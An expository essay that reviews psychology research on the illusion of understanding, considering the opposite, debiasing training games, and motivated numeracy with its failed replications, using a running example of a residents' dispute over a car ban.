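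Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant. All but one also failed a "small telescopes" analysis, which tests whether a replication's result is so small that the original study could hardly have detected it. People who justified their positions came to hold them more strongly.

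Levy recounts an explanation by Steven Sloman, a member of the original team, and a new colleague (Sloman and Vives 2022). They argued that people support some policies for their expected results and others because of a protected value, one they will not trade against anything else. People may also support a policy because it marks them as loyal members of a party. Explaining how a policy works should moderate support only when that support depends on results. For example, Levy says Republican support for an abortion ban would probably not fall any time soon even if someone proved that the ban increased the number of abortions.

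Sloman and Vives tested this with four policies. They expected people to judge two of them, cancelling student debt and capping prescription drug prices, by their consequences, and the other two, background checks for gun buyers and tougher citizenship requirements, by protected values. Explaining the policies lowered people's ratings of how well they understood all four, but moderated their positions only on student debt and drug prices. Sloman and Vives suggested that the policies from 2013 had become matters of party loyalty by the time of Crawford and Ruscio's study eight years later.

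The theory is plausible and fits the results, but the evidence covers only two policies of each kind. Debt and medicine prices both concern household money, for instance, so something other than protected values may separate them from guns and citizenship. The explanation for the failed replications is weaker, because the researchers proposed it after the fact and carbon trading already divided the American parties in 2013. Sloman has since argued, in *The Cost of Conviction* (2026), that people can think about an issue in terms of its outcomes or their sacred values, and that thinking about sacred values makes them less willing to compromise. If so, the same question could affect two supporters of one policy differently. A resident who wants the car ban because she expects cleaner air has a reason to worry if she can't say where the traffic will go, but that gives no reason to worry to a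 neighbour who supports the ban because nobody has a right to poison children, whatever the consequences.

In the largest test, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), people instead took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. Its three replications and extensions involved 5,139 people in Hong Kong after the political conflict there and used more controversial policies. Sloman and Vives's theory would predict no moderation on such issues, but it doesn't predict an increase in extremity. Perhaps people who describe a bitterly contested policy soon start defending their side.

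Other evidence for the original claim is correlational. *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* reports that the more people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after an explanation task, the more they moderated their extreme attitudes. This was true of people both for and against self-restraint during the pandemic. Fernbach and colleagues had found a similar correlation. But a person who answers more cautiously the second time will report both less understanding and a less extreme attitude, even if neither change caused the other.

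Summaries of the replications disagree. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists two attempts to replicate *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, both failures. Levy cites three other papers as successes and judges that explaining policies often does reduce support for them. For the policies in the original study, Crawford and Ruscio's results should count for most, because they followed the original procedure closely with far more people. Explaining may still slightly moderate people's views on policies they judge by their results. The finding that people rate their understanding of a policy lower after trying to explain it has held up much better.

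### Explaining a helicopter, doubting a zipper

The obvious explanation for the lower ratings is that people discover particular gaps in their knowledge. The resident tries to describe what happens after the ban, finds that she has nothing to say about the drivers, and lowers her rating. This would support decomposition, since she would have found the weak point in her own argument.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by asking people about things they had not explained. Participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one of them and then rated all six again. They were asked to explain "precisely how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain". In the second and third experiments, a comparison group typed a description of a bedroom instead. The first two experiments used only devices, such as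 helicopters and sewing machines, while the third also included snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. The table shows how far average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

| | People | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 240 | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Second experiment | 328 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
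| Third experiment | 264 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After people tried to explain how a helicopter works, their confidence that they understood zippers fell at least as much as their confidence that they understood helicopters. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining a different item works better than explaining the item itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. They also describe an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson in which people who explained a national flat tax then said they understood merit pay for teachers less well.

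Ratings fell even among people who had only copied out the description of the bedroom. People often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than the second, so comparing ratings before and after an explanation exaggerates its effect. In the second experiment, ratings fell about half as much without an explanation as with one. Earlier studies had mostly found no fall in their comparison groups, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain.

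If a person doubts her knowledge of zippers after failing to explain a helicopter, she seems to have concluded that she knows less in general than she thought, since she hasn't found a gap in what she knows about zippers. This could help explain why Crawford and Ruscio's participants lost confidence in their understanding but kept their positions. A general sense of ignorance doesn't point to any faulty premise, so it gives a person no particular reason to change her mind about a flat tax.

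### How a mechanism differs from a reason

Even so, the two tasks seem to have different effects. In Crawford and Ruscio's studies, people who justified their positions held them more strongly afterwards, while those who explained a policy did not become more extreme.

Suppose a researcher asks the resident how a car ban would clean the air. A full explanation would start with the council closing the streets. Some drivers would then take the bus, while others would park at the edge of the zone, drive around it or go to another town. Traffic in the centre would fall, and pollution would fall with it, by an amount that depends on how much dirty air blows in from elsewhere. The resident is likely to get stuck on the drivers, because she assumed in her speech that the traffic would disappear and has never wondered how many drivers would do each of these things.

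If the researcher asks for her reasons instead, she can repeat what she said at the meeting. Fernbach and colleagues observe that reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles, which don't require much knowledge. A list of reasons fills in the top of an argument map but can omit the unstated co-premises.

The tasks also put people in different roles. Someone who gives reasons for her own position acts as its advocate, and Mercier and Sperber would expect her to think mainly of points in its favour. Explaining how a policy works is the same task whether or not she likes the policy, so even the shopkeeper would have to describe how a car ban would work.

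Fernbach and colleagues cite evidence that deliberating about a position tends to make it more extreme, including Abraham Tesser's 1978 review, *Self-Generated Attitude Change*. They suggest that people who look for reasons selectively recall the ones on their own side. In their second experiment, though, views seemed to become more extreme only when the reason was itself a verdict on the policy (something like "it's a terrible idea"). Other kinds of reason made no difference.

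Tesser's finding is compatible with that of Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, whose participants mostly kept their choice in a moral dilemma even after reading reasons on both sides. Tesser studied how extreme an attitude is, while Stanley and colleagues studied whether people reverse a decision. The resident could go from fairly keen on the ban to passionate about it after an hour of thinking alone, and back to fairly keen after reading the shopkeeper's letter, without ever coming close to opposing the ban.

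Asking people for their reasons can also weaken a conviction if they have few to give. The review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* describes a hypothesis from the psychologist Gregory Maio that people absorb many of their values without question and never need to defend them. Asking people to analyse their reasons can then change a value, but only if they have no ready justification for it. Widely shared values should be the most vulnerable, since hardly anyone challenges them. A mild challenge may also prompt people to prepare a defence, which makes the value harder to change later.

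There is slight evidence of this in Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment. People rated their understanding slightly lower after listing reasons, and the drop came from those who could not think of any. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, people who wrote out their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory became less convinced of it. Lack of practice may also explain that result, though the study had no comparison group that skipped the reflection.

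Explaining a mechanism might also moderate opinions for a reason unrelated to ignorance. In a 1982 experiment that Fernbach and colleagues cite, Patricia Linville asked people to judge a chocolate-chip cookie on either two qualities or six, such as chewiness and butteriness. Those who considered six gave less extreme evaluations. A person who explains a policy may likewise notice more of its effects, some good and some bad, and settle on a milder view. If so, an argument map with many branches ought to moderate opinions as much as an explanation does, even for someone who understands the policy perfectly.

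### Whether people should lose confidence

Fernbach and colleagues recommend asking people to explain a policy as a way to reduce bias. Levy replies that this can leave people with worse beliefs than they started with. Very few people who support vaccination could explain in detail how a vaccine works, let alone how companies make and distribute it. They are still right to support it, because they rely on people who know. A supporter who finds that she can't explain vaccines has learned nothing new about vaccines themselves, so if her support weakens, she has lost confidence in a justified belief for a bad reason.

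Levy gives two arguments that people's views on policy depend on the word of others. First, if you know someone's party, you can predict her opinions on many unrelated policies, which would be surprising if she had worked out the effects of each one for herself. Second, there is evidence that people feel more knowledgeable about a subject when experts understand it, which suggests that they rely on those experts without realising it. In Levy's view, they lose confidence because they also believe that a responsible person accepts only what she has examined for herself. He calls this belief epistemic individualism and thinks it is mistaken.

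The objection is strongest where experts are reliable. Levy accepts that some of the policies in these experiments may belong to fields where experts judge little better than anyone else, and that losing confidence in one's views on those policies might be an improvement. But he sees no sign that participants can tell which fields those are. If he is right, explaining makes people trust their views less in general, without helping them judge which views deserve trust.

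Levy's argument depends on people giving up some of their support for a policy, and Crawford and Ruscio's participants did not. They rated their understanding of the policies lower but kept their positions, which is what Levy thinks a sensible person who relies on experts should do. A stubborn partisan would do the same, and researchers can't distinguish the two using ratings of understanding and extremity.

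An earlier study by Meyers and colleagues, summarised in their 2023 paper, gets closer to separating them because it gave participants someone to defer to. People tried to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then learned what either professional economists or members of the public agreed on. They revised their opinions more when the consensus came from economists, whereas people who had not tried to explain anything showed no such difference. Trying to explain how a helicopter takes off had the same effect. So people who have just failed to explain something may pay more attention to who is likely to know the answer, even when they learned nothing about the question from failing.

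## Debiasing exercises: considering the opposite and training by game

People who tried and failed to explain a flat tax learned that they understood it less well than they had thought, but they didn't learn how to judge evidence better. Psychologists have designed debiasing exercises to teach that skill. Some are a single question that readers ask themselves as they read. Others are lessons of about an hour in which people learn to recognise several common errors and practise avoiding them.

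### The same study with the opposite result

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 Stanford students, some for capital punishment and some against it, short descriptions of two studies. One found that the death penalty deterred crime, and the other found that it did not. Each side thought the study that supported its view was the better research, and after reading both, each side felt more committed to its position.

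Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, looked for a way to prevent this polarisation. They again gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two conflicting studies, this time in three groups of forty. The group given no special instructions became more polarised. A second group, told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, much as a judge instructs a jury, became just as polarised. The researchers told the third group to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This group polarised significantly less than the others.

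Suppose the resident who wants to ban cars reads a study of a city where pollution fell after a ban. She thinks the study is good because the researchers measured the air for a whole year. If she asks herself whether she is being fair, she will say yes, since a year of measurements is a strength. But if she imagines that the same researchers had found more pollution, she may think that a year is too short or that the weather might have been unusual, and those doubts apply equally to the study she read.

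Lord and colleagues argue that biases like hers come from failing to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. The question about the opposite result brings such a possibility to mind, which trying harder to be fair doesn't do. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which people tested their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also helped, even without any instruction to consider it.

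Participants' desire to please the researchers is unlikely to explain these results. The instruction to be unbiased made it more obvious what the researchers hoped to see, so participants who wanted to please them should have responded to it at least as strongly as to the instruction to consider the opposite.

However, people may have polarised less because they became equally harsh on both studies, not because they became more discerning. Polarisation may also be rarer than the 1979 experiment suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that people seldom become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, and that some apparent cases are neutral people adopting a moderate position.

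### Explaining how things could be otherwise

Explaining why something might be true makes it seem more likely, even to people with no stake in it. In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, students read the first half of a police file about a shooting, which contained weak evidence against Bill Briggs. Some had to name the most likely culprit and give their reasons before reading on. The rest of the file added evidence against Briggs but also raised serious doubts about his guilt. Students who had named a suspect remembered the facts as more consistent with Briggs's guilt, and suggested more lines of investigation focused on him, than students who had only read the file.

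This resembles what happened to Crawford and Ruscio's participants, who held their positions more strongly after justifying them. But O'Brien also found that when students had to explain why their suspect might be innocent as well as why he might be guilty, they were no more biased than students who had never named a suspect.

The alternative people consider does not have to be the opposite of what they believe. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave 307 students files on two firefighters, one successful and one not. On a test of whether they preferred risky or cautious actions, both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the files showed no link between risk-taking and success. Each student then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might make no difference. Some then explained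 another of these possibilities, while the others did maths problems.

Everyone then rated the link on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 7 (none) to 13 (strongly positive). Students who had explained only why risk-takers do better averaged 10.12, and those who had explained only why risk-takers do worse averaged 5.87. Groups that had explained two possibilities averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, whichever two they were. This was close to the 8.24 average of students who had explained nothing.

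Students who explained "worse" and "no difference" gave almost the same ratings as those who explained "better" and "no difference", so they were not averaging their two explanations. They were also as confident as everyone else, so the second explanation had not just confused them. When they justified their ratings, they mentioned other possibilities as often as the ones they had explained. Hirt and Markman conclude that thinking through one alternative leads people to consider others, though their third experiment suggests that the alternative has to be plausible.

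So it may be enough for the resident to explain how a car ban could make no difference to the air, perhaps because the traffic would move to the surrounding streets. She doesn't have to imagine that the ban would make the air dirtier.

Still, the students' ratings returned to 8.24, not 7. They seem to have already believed that firefighting rewards a taste for risk, and the exercise did not change that belief. It removed only the slant the researchers had introduced a few minutes earlier, which was probably much easier to shift than a political opinion held for ten years.

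Asking for too many alternatives can also backfire, as Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found when they asked people to think of as many as ten ways a past event might have turned out. The participants found this difficult, and may have taken the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way. A teacher who wants the resident to doubt her argument should therefore ask for one or two objections, because a resident who struggles to think of ten may decide that her case is stronger than she thought.

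### Warnings and procedures

Teachers often try to reduce bias by telling people about it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave up on this approach after it failed in their earlier research, as they explain in *Creating Convergence*. In that research, pairs of people played the two sides in a lawsuit and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did, although both had read the same documents. Telling people about this bias neither reduced it nor made the pairs more likely to settle. People expected their opponent to show the bias but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

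The researchers then tested a task on 98 business students, whom they paired as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a motorcycle accident. Each pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and delays cost both sides money. Before making their predictions, students in about half the pairs read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

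The plaintiff's prediction of the award was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's among pairs who made no lists, but only $4,676 higher among pairs who did. Nine of the 26 pairs without lists failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with them. The instructions for the list also contained a mild warning, but warnings alone had achieved nothing before, so the list probably accounts for most of the difference.

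People who are warned about bias usually decide that the warning applies to the other side. Someone who has to write down three weaknesses in her own case can do so without believing that she is biased, and she then has those weaknesses in front of her when she makes her prediction.

### A detective game

IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid for the best-known attempt to teach such procedures. For *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues ran two experiments in Pittsburgh, each covering three biases. They randomly assigned people to watch a half-hour video or play a computer game for about an hour. The video defined the biases, showed actors committing them and suggested ways to avoid them.

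In the first experiment's game, the player is an amateur detective searching for a missing neighbour. She makes decisions on limited evidence, such as how to check a suspicion about one of the characters. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased her decisions were and works through practice problems. In one type of problem, a cake has turned out well after the baker replaced several usual ingredients, and the player must find out whether the honey was responsible. Many people would bake another cake with honey, but the game teaches them to leave it out and keep everything else the same.

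Participants took a test of each bias before the training, immediately after it, and again after eight weeks in the first experiment or twelve in the second. The table shows the reduction in each bias as an effect size (*d*), measured against scores before the training.

| | Game, straight after | Game, weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot: thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
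| Confirmation bias: seeking evidence that fits the hypothesis | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Attribution error: blaming character and overlooking circumstances | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring: relying too much on the first number or fact | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection: assuming that others think as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness: judging probability by resemblance | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

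Each experiment combined its three biases into one score. By that score, the games reduced bias by 46% and 32% immediately, and by 35% and 24% at the follow-up. The videos reduced it by 19% and 26% immediately, and by about a fifth in both experiments at the follow-up.

These reductions are impressive for so short a lesson, but Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so part of the improvement may come from taking a similar test again. About a fifth of participants also missed the follow-up. The blind-spot test asks people to compare their own bias with other people's, and someone who has just spent an hour hearing that everyone is biased knows what to answer, even if she judges evidence no differently than before.

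The comparison between game and video is more reliable, since the researchers assigned people to them at random. It also helps distinguish knowing about a bias from avoiding it. Morewedge and colleagues tested how well people could recognise each bias in a description. In the first experiment, both groups began at about 35 out of 100. The video raised the average to 69 and the game only to 59, yet the game's players showed much less bias in their own answers. The game's advantage could come from its feedback, practice problems or greater length, but it clearly did not come from teaching people more about biases.

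The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias it had not taught. It covered three of the six forms the researchers tested, and eight weeks later, players were still less biased on the other three (*d* = 0.65).

### A race on a cold morning

The people who provided the training also gave these tests, so participants knew what the researchers were looking for. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game would help when nothing reminded people of it. Business students at HEC Paris signed up to play it at various times over 20 days. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes. Different staff ran the class, and nobody mentioned a connection with the game. Some students had played it before the class, and others had not.

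The case puts the student in charge of a motor-racing team that has to decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing would be expensive, and racing looks attractive unless the engine is likely to fail. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph, with a different scale, shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

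Of the 108 untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 trained ones. Sellier and colleagues describe the trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these figures give a reduction of about 19%, or 13 percentage points (confidence interval roughly 2 to 24 points). Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had trained within the previous eleven days.

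Because students chose their own sessions, the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. The trained students scored slightly higher on a test of whether people question their first intuitions, but the difference in how many chose to race remained after the researchers adjusted for this score and for grades. The difference was even larger among the 50 students who played within a day before or after the case, who probably differed little in how early they tended to sign up. Half of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not.

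It is less clear what the trained students had learned. In their written explanations, they gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more against it. They were also no more likely to mention the temperature, the fact that made withdrawing the right choice. If the game had taught them to look for evidence against racing, they should have found more of it. As Sellier and colleagues acknowledge, students may also have written these arguments to justify a decision they had already made.

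The training may have only made students more cautious. Sellier and colleagues reply that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this lower confidence did not account for their choices. This does not rule out caution, because a person can be confident that the safe option is best. A better test would add a second case in which the evidence favoured racing. More discerning students would race in that case and withdraw in the original, while students who were only more cautious would withdraw in both.

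### Beliefs people care about

In both studies, the researchers supplied the hypothesis, and people could abandon it without admitting that they or their friends had been wrong. Nobody in the racing class had spent years arguing that engines work well in the cold, and the players of the detective game had no attachment to the hypothesis about honey. A person who tests neutral hypotheses well may still be one-sided about her own opinions.

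To show that training reduces myside bias itself, researchers would have to train people and then test how they judge evidence on issues where they had already taken sides. Neither Morewedge and colleagues nor Sellier and colleagues did this. A resident who played the game might ask whether shops on Mill Street had also closed in years when nobody was proposing a ban. That is a good question, but she could use it only to rebut the shopkeeper and never ask anything similar about the dirty air.

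Researchers have tested considering the opposite on beliefs that matter to people, with mixed results. The capital punishment experiment succeeded, but when Daniel Laughlin repeated it for a doctoral dissertation in 2001, the effect on views about capital punishment was not statistically significant. The effect on views about technology in education, which probably arouse less passion, was significant. In a 1985 study by Stephen Hoch, business students predicted their job offers and starting salaries much more accurately after listing reasons why their hopes might not come true. But Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that imagining what could go wrong made people less optimistic about other people's plans but not about their own.

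In the most discouraging study, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American trial lawyers to set a minimum goal for a current case and estimate their chances of achieving it. The lawyers tended to be overconfident, and those who had to list reasons why they might fail were no better at predicting the outcome. The business students in the motorcycle case had held their roles for less than an hour and may never have thought about the weaknesses in their side. A lawyer preparing for trial has usually thought about such weaknesses at length and already has an answer to each. The same could be true of a campaigner who has defended the car ban at a dozen meetings.

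The exercise is also hard to apply to some beliefs. The resident can imagine a study of air pollution with the opposite result, but her neighbour, who thinks that nobody has a right to poison children, isn't relying on a study. He would need a different question, such as whether he would apply the same principle to his own wood stove.

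## Whether better reasoners only defend their side better

People who have an answer to every objection gain little from listing objections. Some people worry that training in reasoning makes this more common. In his 2007 essay "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, warned that people who have learned about biases can find one in any argument they dislike, and so reject more of what their opponents say without correcting more of their own mistakes. If he is right about most people, teaching them to take arguments apart could do harm.

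### The ammunition argument as a map

The worry is itself an argument, so it can go on a map:

- Conclusion: teaching people to find flaws in arguments makes them harder to move.
  - Because:
    - On disputed questions, people reason mainly to defend positions they already hold.
    - Someone who is good at finding flaws can defend a position better.
    - Unstated: she will look for flaws mainly in the other side's arguments.

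These premises support the conclusion only when taken together. If the resident searched her own case for flaws as hard as she searches the shopkeeper's letter, the lesson would weaken her bad arguments as well as his, and it wouldn't be worrying if she defended the rest of her case better. The conclusion is also vaguer than it looks. It is an improvement if bad arguments are less likely to persuade her, so the argument is worrying only if good arguments stop persuading her too.

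Work by Haidt and by Mercier and Sperber supports the first premise. Researchers have tested the other two mostly by comparing people who already differ in knowledge or skill, to see whether the more capable ones are more one-sided.

### Students who knew more about politics

The classic evidence comes from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), which reports two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The students took a 17-question quiz on political knowledge, with questions such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a veto. Taber and Lodge predicted that the students who knew the most would be the most biased, because they had "greater ammunition" against unwelcome arguments.

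In one task, students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled only with its source, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). They were told to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to other students. The most knowledgeable third still took 70 to 75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened, on average, six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

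In another task, students rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against. The most knowledgeable third rated their own side's arguments as stronger on both issues. The least knowledgeable third mostly showed little bias, although on gun control in the first experiment they were as biased as the others. Knowledgeable students also spent longer reading arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts. Students made far more comments on arguments they disagreed with than on those they agreed with, and almost all of the comments on the opposing arguments were critical.

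The knowledgeable students were further apart after reading and rating arguments on both sides of affirmative action, with positions about 27% more extreme than before. This is better evidence of polarisation than the 1979 capital punishment study, whose participants only reported how they thought their views had changed. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, since it would have made extreme positions milder.

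But Taber and Lodge had no group that answered the attitude questions twice without reading any arguments. Thinking about an issue can make attitudes more extreme, as Tesser's review found, and people who know a lot about politics have more to think about. The groups were also small, with about forty students in each third.

The quiz didn't measure reasoning, which is a bigger problem for anyone who teaches it. A student who knows how Congress overrides a veto probably follows politics closely, has heard most of the arguments about guns and has practised answering them. But she may be no better than her classmates at noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

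### A table that invites a mistake

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, came closer to measuring reasoning. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to draw sound conclusions from numbers. Then they showed each person the results of an invented study. In one version, the study tested a new skin cream on patients with a rash:

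| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who did not use it.

Patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 people who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 (84%) who did not use it. Most people first think the cream works, because only 75 of its users got worse and twice as many people got better with it as without it. Those raw numbers can't settle the question, because more than twice as many people used the cream as went without.

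Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts, comparing across the top row and comparing down the first column, would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same table with the column headings swapped, so that the shortcuts wrongly suggested the cream didn't work. Two other groups saw the same numbers in a study of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. Across all four versions, 59% of participants answered wrongly.

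Kahan and colleagues argue that people who are good with numbers use that skill only when they dislike the answer that first appears right, a pattern they call motivated numeracy. Suppose a table shows that crime fell in 223 of the cities with a gun ban and rose in only 75. A supporter of gun control likes this answer and doesn't check it. An opponent dislikes it, so he looks at the table again. If he is good with numbers, he works out the percentages and finds that cities without a ban did better. When the headings are swapped, the supporter checks instead. Kahan and colleagues argue that this pattern protects people's standing among friends and allies, who would think less of them for changing sides.

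The results fitted this account. In the skin-cream versions, numerate people did much better than others, whatever their politics. In the gun versions, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's party. People who had got three numeracy questions right were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it supported their political views than if it contradicted them. Among people who had got seven right, the gap was 45 points, an estimated difference of 20 points, give or take 16.

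Even taken at face value, the experiment does not show that numeracy makes people less accurate. Numerate participants found the correct answer more often than others when they liked it, and about as often when they didn't. Like the supporter of the car ban who spots fallacies only in her opponents' arguments, they are more discerning overall but less even-handed, so a society of such people might be better informed and still disagree more.

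### The replications

Motivated numeracy is one of the best-known findings about political reasoning, but it has not held up well. The first large preregistered test was *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, with 3,000 participants. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, it found no general tendency for numeracy to strengthen the effect of ideology. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, classify its results as mixed, while Persson later co-wrote a paper describing it as a failure to replicate. Stagnaro and colleagues list six failures, three mixed results and one independent success, in Australia.

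Members of the original team replied that many of the failed studies had used small samples of easily recruited volunteers, who may not reason about politics as typical Americans do. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population, and checked with a member of the original team that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

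People showed partisan bias, as they were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the topic of the original study, more numerate people were if anything less biased. Participants with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when they liked the answer, while those with above-average numeracy were only 2 points more accurate, although this difference could be due to chance.

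McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, also found partisan bias that was unrelated to numeracy, in studies of gun control with 2,799 participants. If Kahan and colleagues were right, people who reached a welcome correct answer should have done so by working out the percentages. Instead, the reasons people gave showed that they reached the correct answer more often when they welcomed it, but for invalid reasons. People will accept almost any reason for a conclusion they like, so they don't need to be good with numbers to be biased about them.

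McKenna and Dunning also report that statistical training did not reduce the bias, which agrees with an older result. In "Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence" (2013), the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed experiments in which people judged evidence, produced arguments or tested hypotheses on matters where they had taken sides. The size of their myside bias had very little to do with their intelligence. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (2020) cites work in which college entrance scores were unrelated to many other biases.

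If intelligence and numeracy don't reduce myside bias, improving them won't make people fairer to their opponents, though there isn't much sign that it makes them less fair either. A shopkeeper who learns to work out percentages will probably still favour studies that suit him about as much as before, but he will read all of them more accurately.

### Different beliefs without any motive

A further difficulty with this research is that someone who rates studies that support her beliefs above those that contradict them may just be using her beliefs to judge the studies, with no wish to protect those beliefs.

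Suppose the resident thinks it 90% likely that car bans clean the air, and the shopkeeper thinks it only 10% likely. Both believe that half of all studies are sound and report the truth, and that the other half are so careless that their results are no better than a coin toss. They both read a study reporting that pollution rose after a ban.

The resident reasons that a sound study would report this only if bans don't work, which she thinks has a 10% chance of being true. A careless study would report it half the time. The probability that the study is sound is therefore

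0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%.

The shopkeeper thinks a sound study had a 90% chance of finding this, so the same calculation gives 64%. Both would reverse their judgment of a study that found pollution fell. They agree about how research works, and neither cares what the answer turns out to be, but to an observer they look like partisans who admire whatever research supports them.

Expectations can strongly affect how people read data. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,500 Americans tables about the pandemic that were similar to the skin-cream table. One table, designed to have no political meaning, compared how often COVID-19 and influenza patients had a dry cough. Whichever result the table showed, 86% of participants concluded that the cough was more common with COVID-19, presumably because they had heard that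 it was. Democrats and Republicans did not differ reliably in their answers to the political questions, which were about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine.

Prior beliefs could also produce the numeracy pattern. Stagnaro and colleagues point out that people who score well on reasoning tests may rely more on their prior beliefs, and Democrats and Republicans believe different things about guns. They therefore measured participants' beliefs about whether each policy worked. People were 6 points more accurate when the answer matched their prior belief. Accounting for these beliefs left the effect of party almost unchanged, at 8 points, so something else seems to bias people too. But a short survey measures beliefs only roughly, and some of what looks like party loyalty could be due to beliefs it didn't capture.

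In Yu and Opfer's study of 1,000 people, numeracy did not increase participants' bias towards their party, but it did seem to increase their bias towards their prior opinions, even about the skin cream. This is a weak reason to revive the theory, because the analysis was unplanned and participants did about as well as they would have by guessing. On the skin-cream question, they were more accurate when the data contradicted their opinion (61%) than when the data supported it (37%), which neither theory would predict.

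In the car ban calculation, the resident lowers her confidence in bans from 90% to 75% after reading that pollution rose, because the study might be sound. If she then reads a study that found the opposite, she goes back to 90%. Her prior belief makes her rate the two studies very differently, yet she moves towards each of them. Prior beliefs can therefore explain why Taber and Lodge's students rated their own side's arguments higher, but in this simple model they can't explain why balanced reading made some of the students more extreme.

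### Arguments about the issue a person cares about most

The ammunition argument depends most on evidence that people become more polarised after reading both sides, but researchers have had trouble finding it. Taber and Lodge thought this was because earlier experiments used dull arguments about issues participants didn't care about. Velez and Liu (2024) addressed this objection in *Confronting Core Issues* by asking people to describe, in their own words, the political issue they felt most strongly about. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments for and against each person's position on the spot.

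Participants' answers covered 57 subjects. Abortion, health care, guns, immigration and the environment made up just under half of the answers, so picking one issue for everyone would have missed what most people cared about. GPT-3's arguments were of reasonable quality. When 200 other people compared some of them with arguments from Kialo, a website where volunteers map debates, they preferred GPT-3's 45% of the time.

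In one experiment, people rated arguments on a seven-point scale. On the issue they cared about most, they rated arguments for their own side 2.7 points higher than arguments against it. On an issue that mattered less to them, the gap was under half a point. They also wrote more dismissive comments about opposing arguments, and spent longer on them, when they cared more about the issue. These results match what Taber and Lodge found, but the participants' attitudes did not become more extreme.

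So a person can be quick to find fault with an argument without moving further from its conclusion. The ammunition argument equates the two. The shopkeeper may write three scornful notes in the margin of a report on air pollution and still come away a little less sure of his own view.

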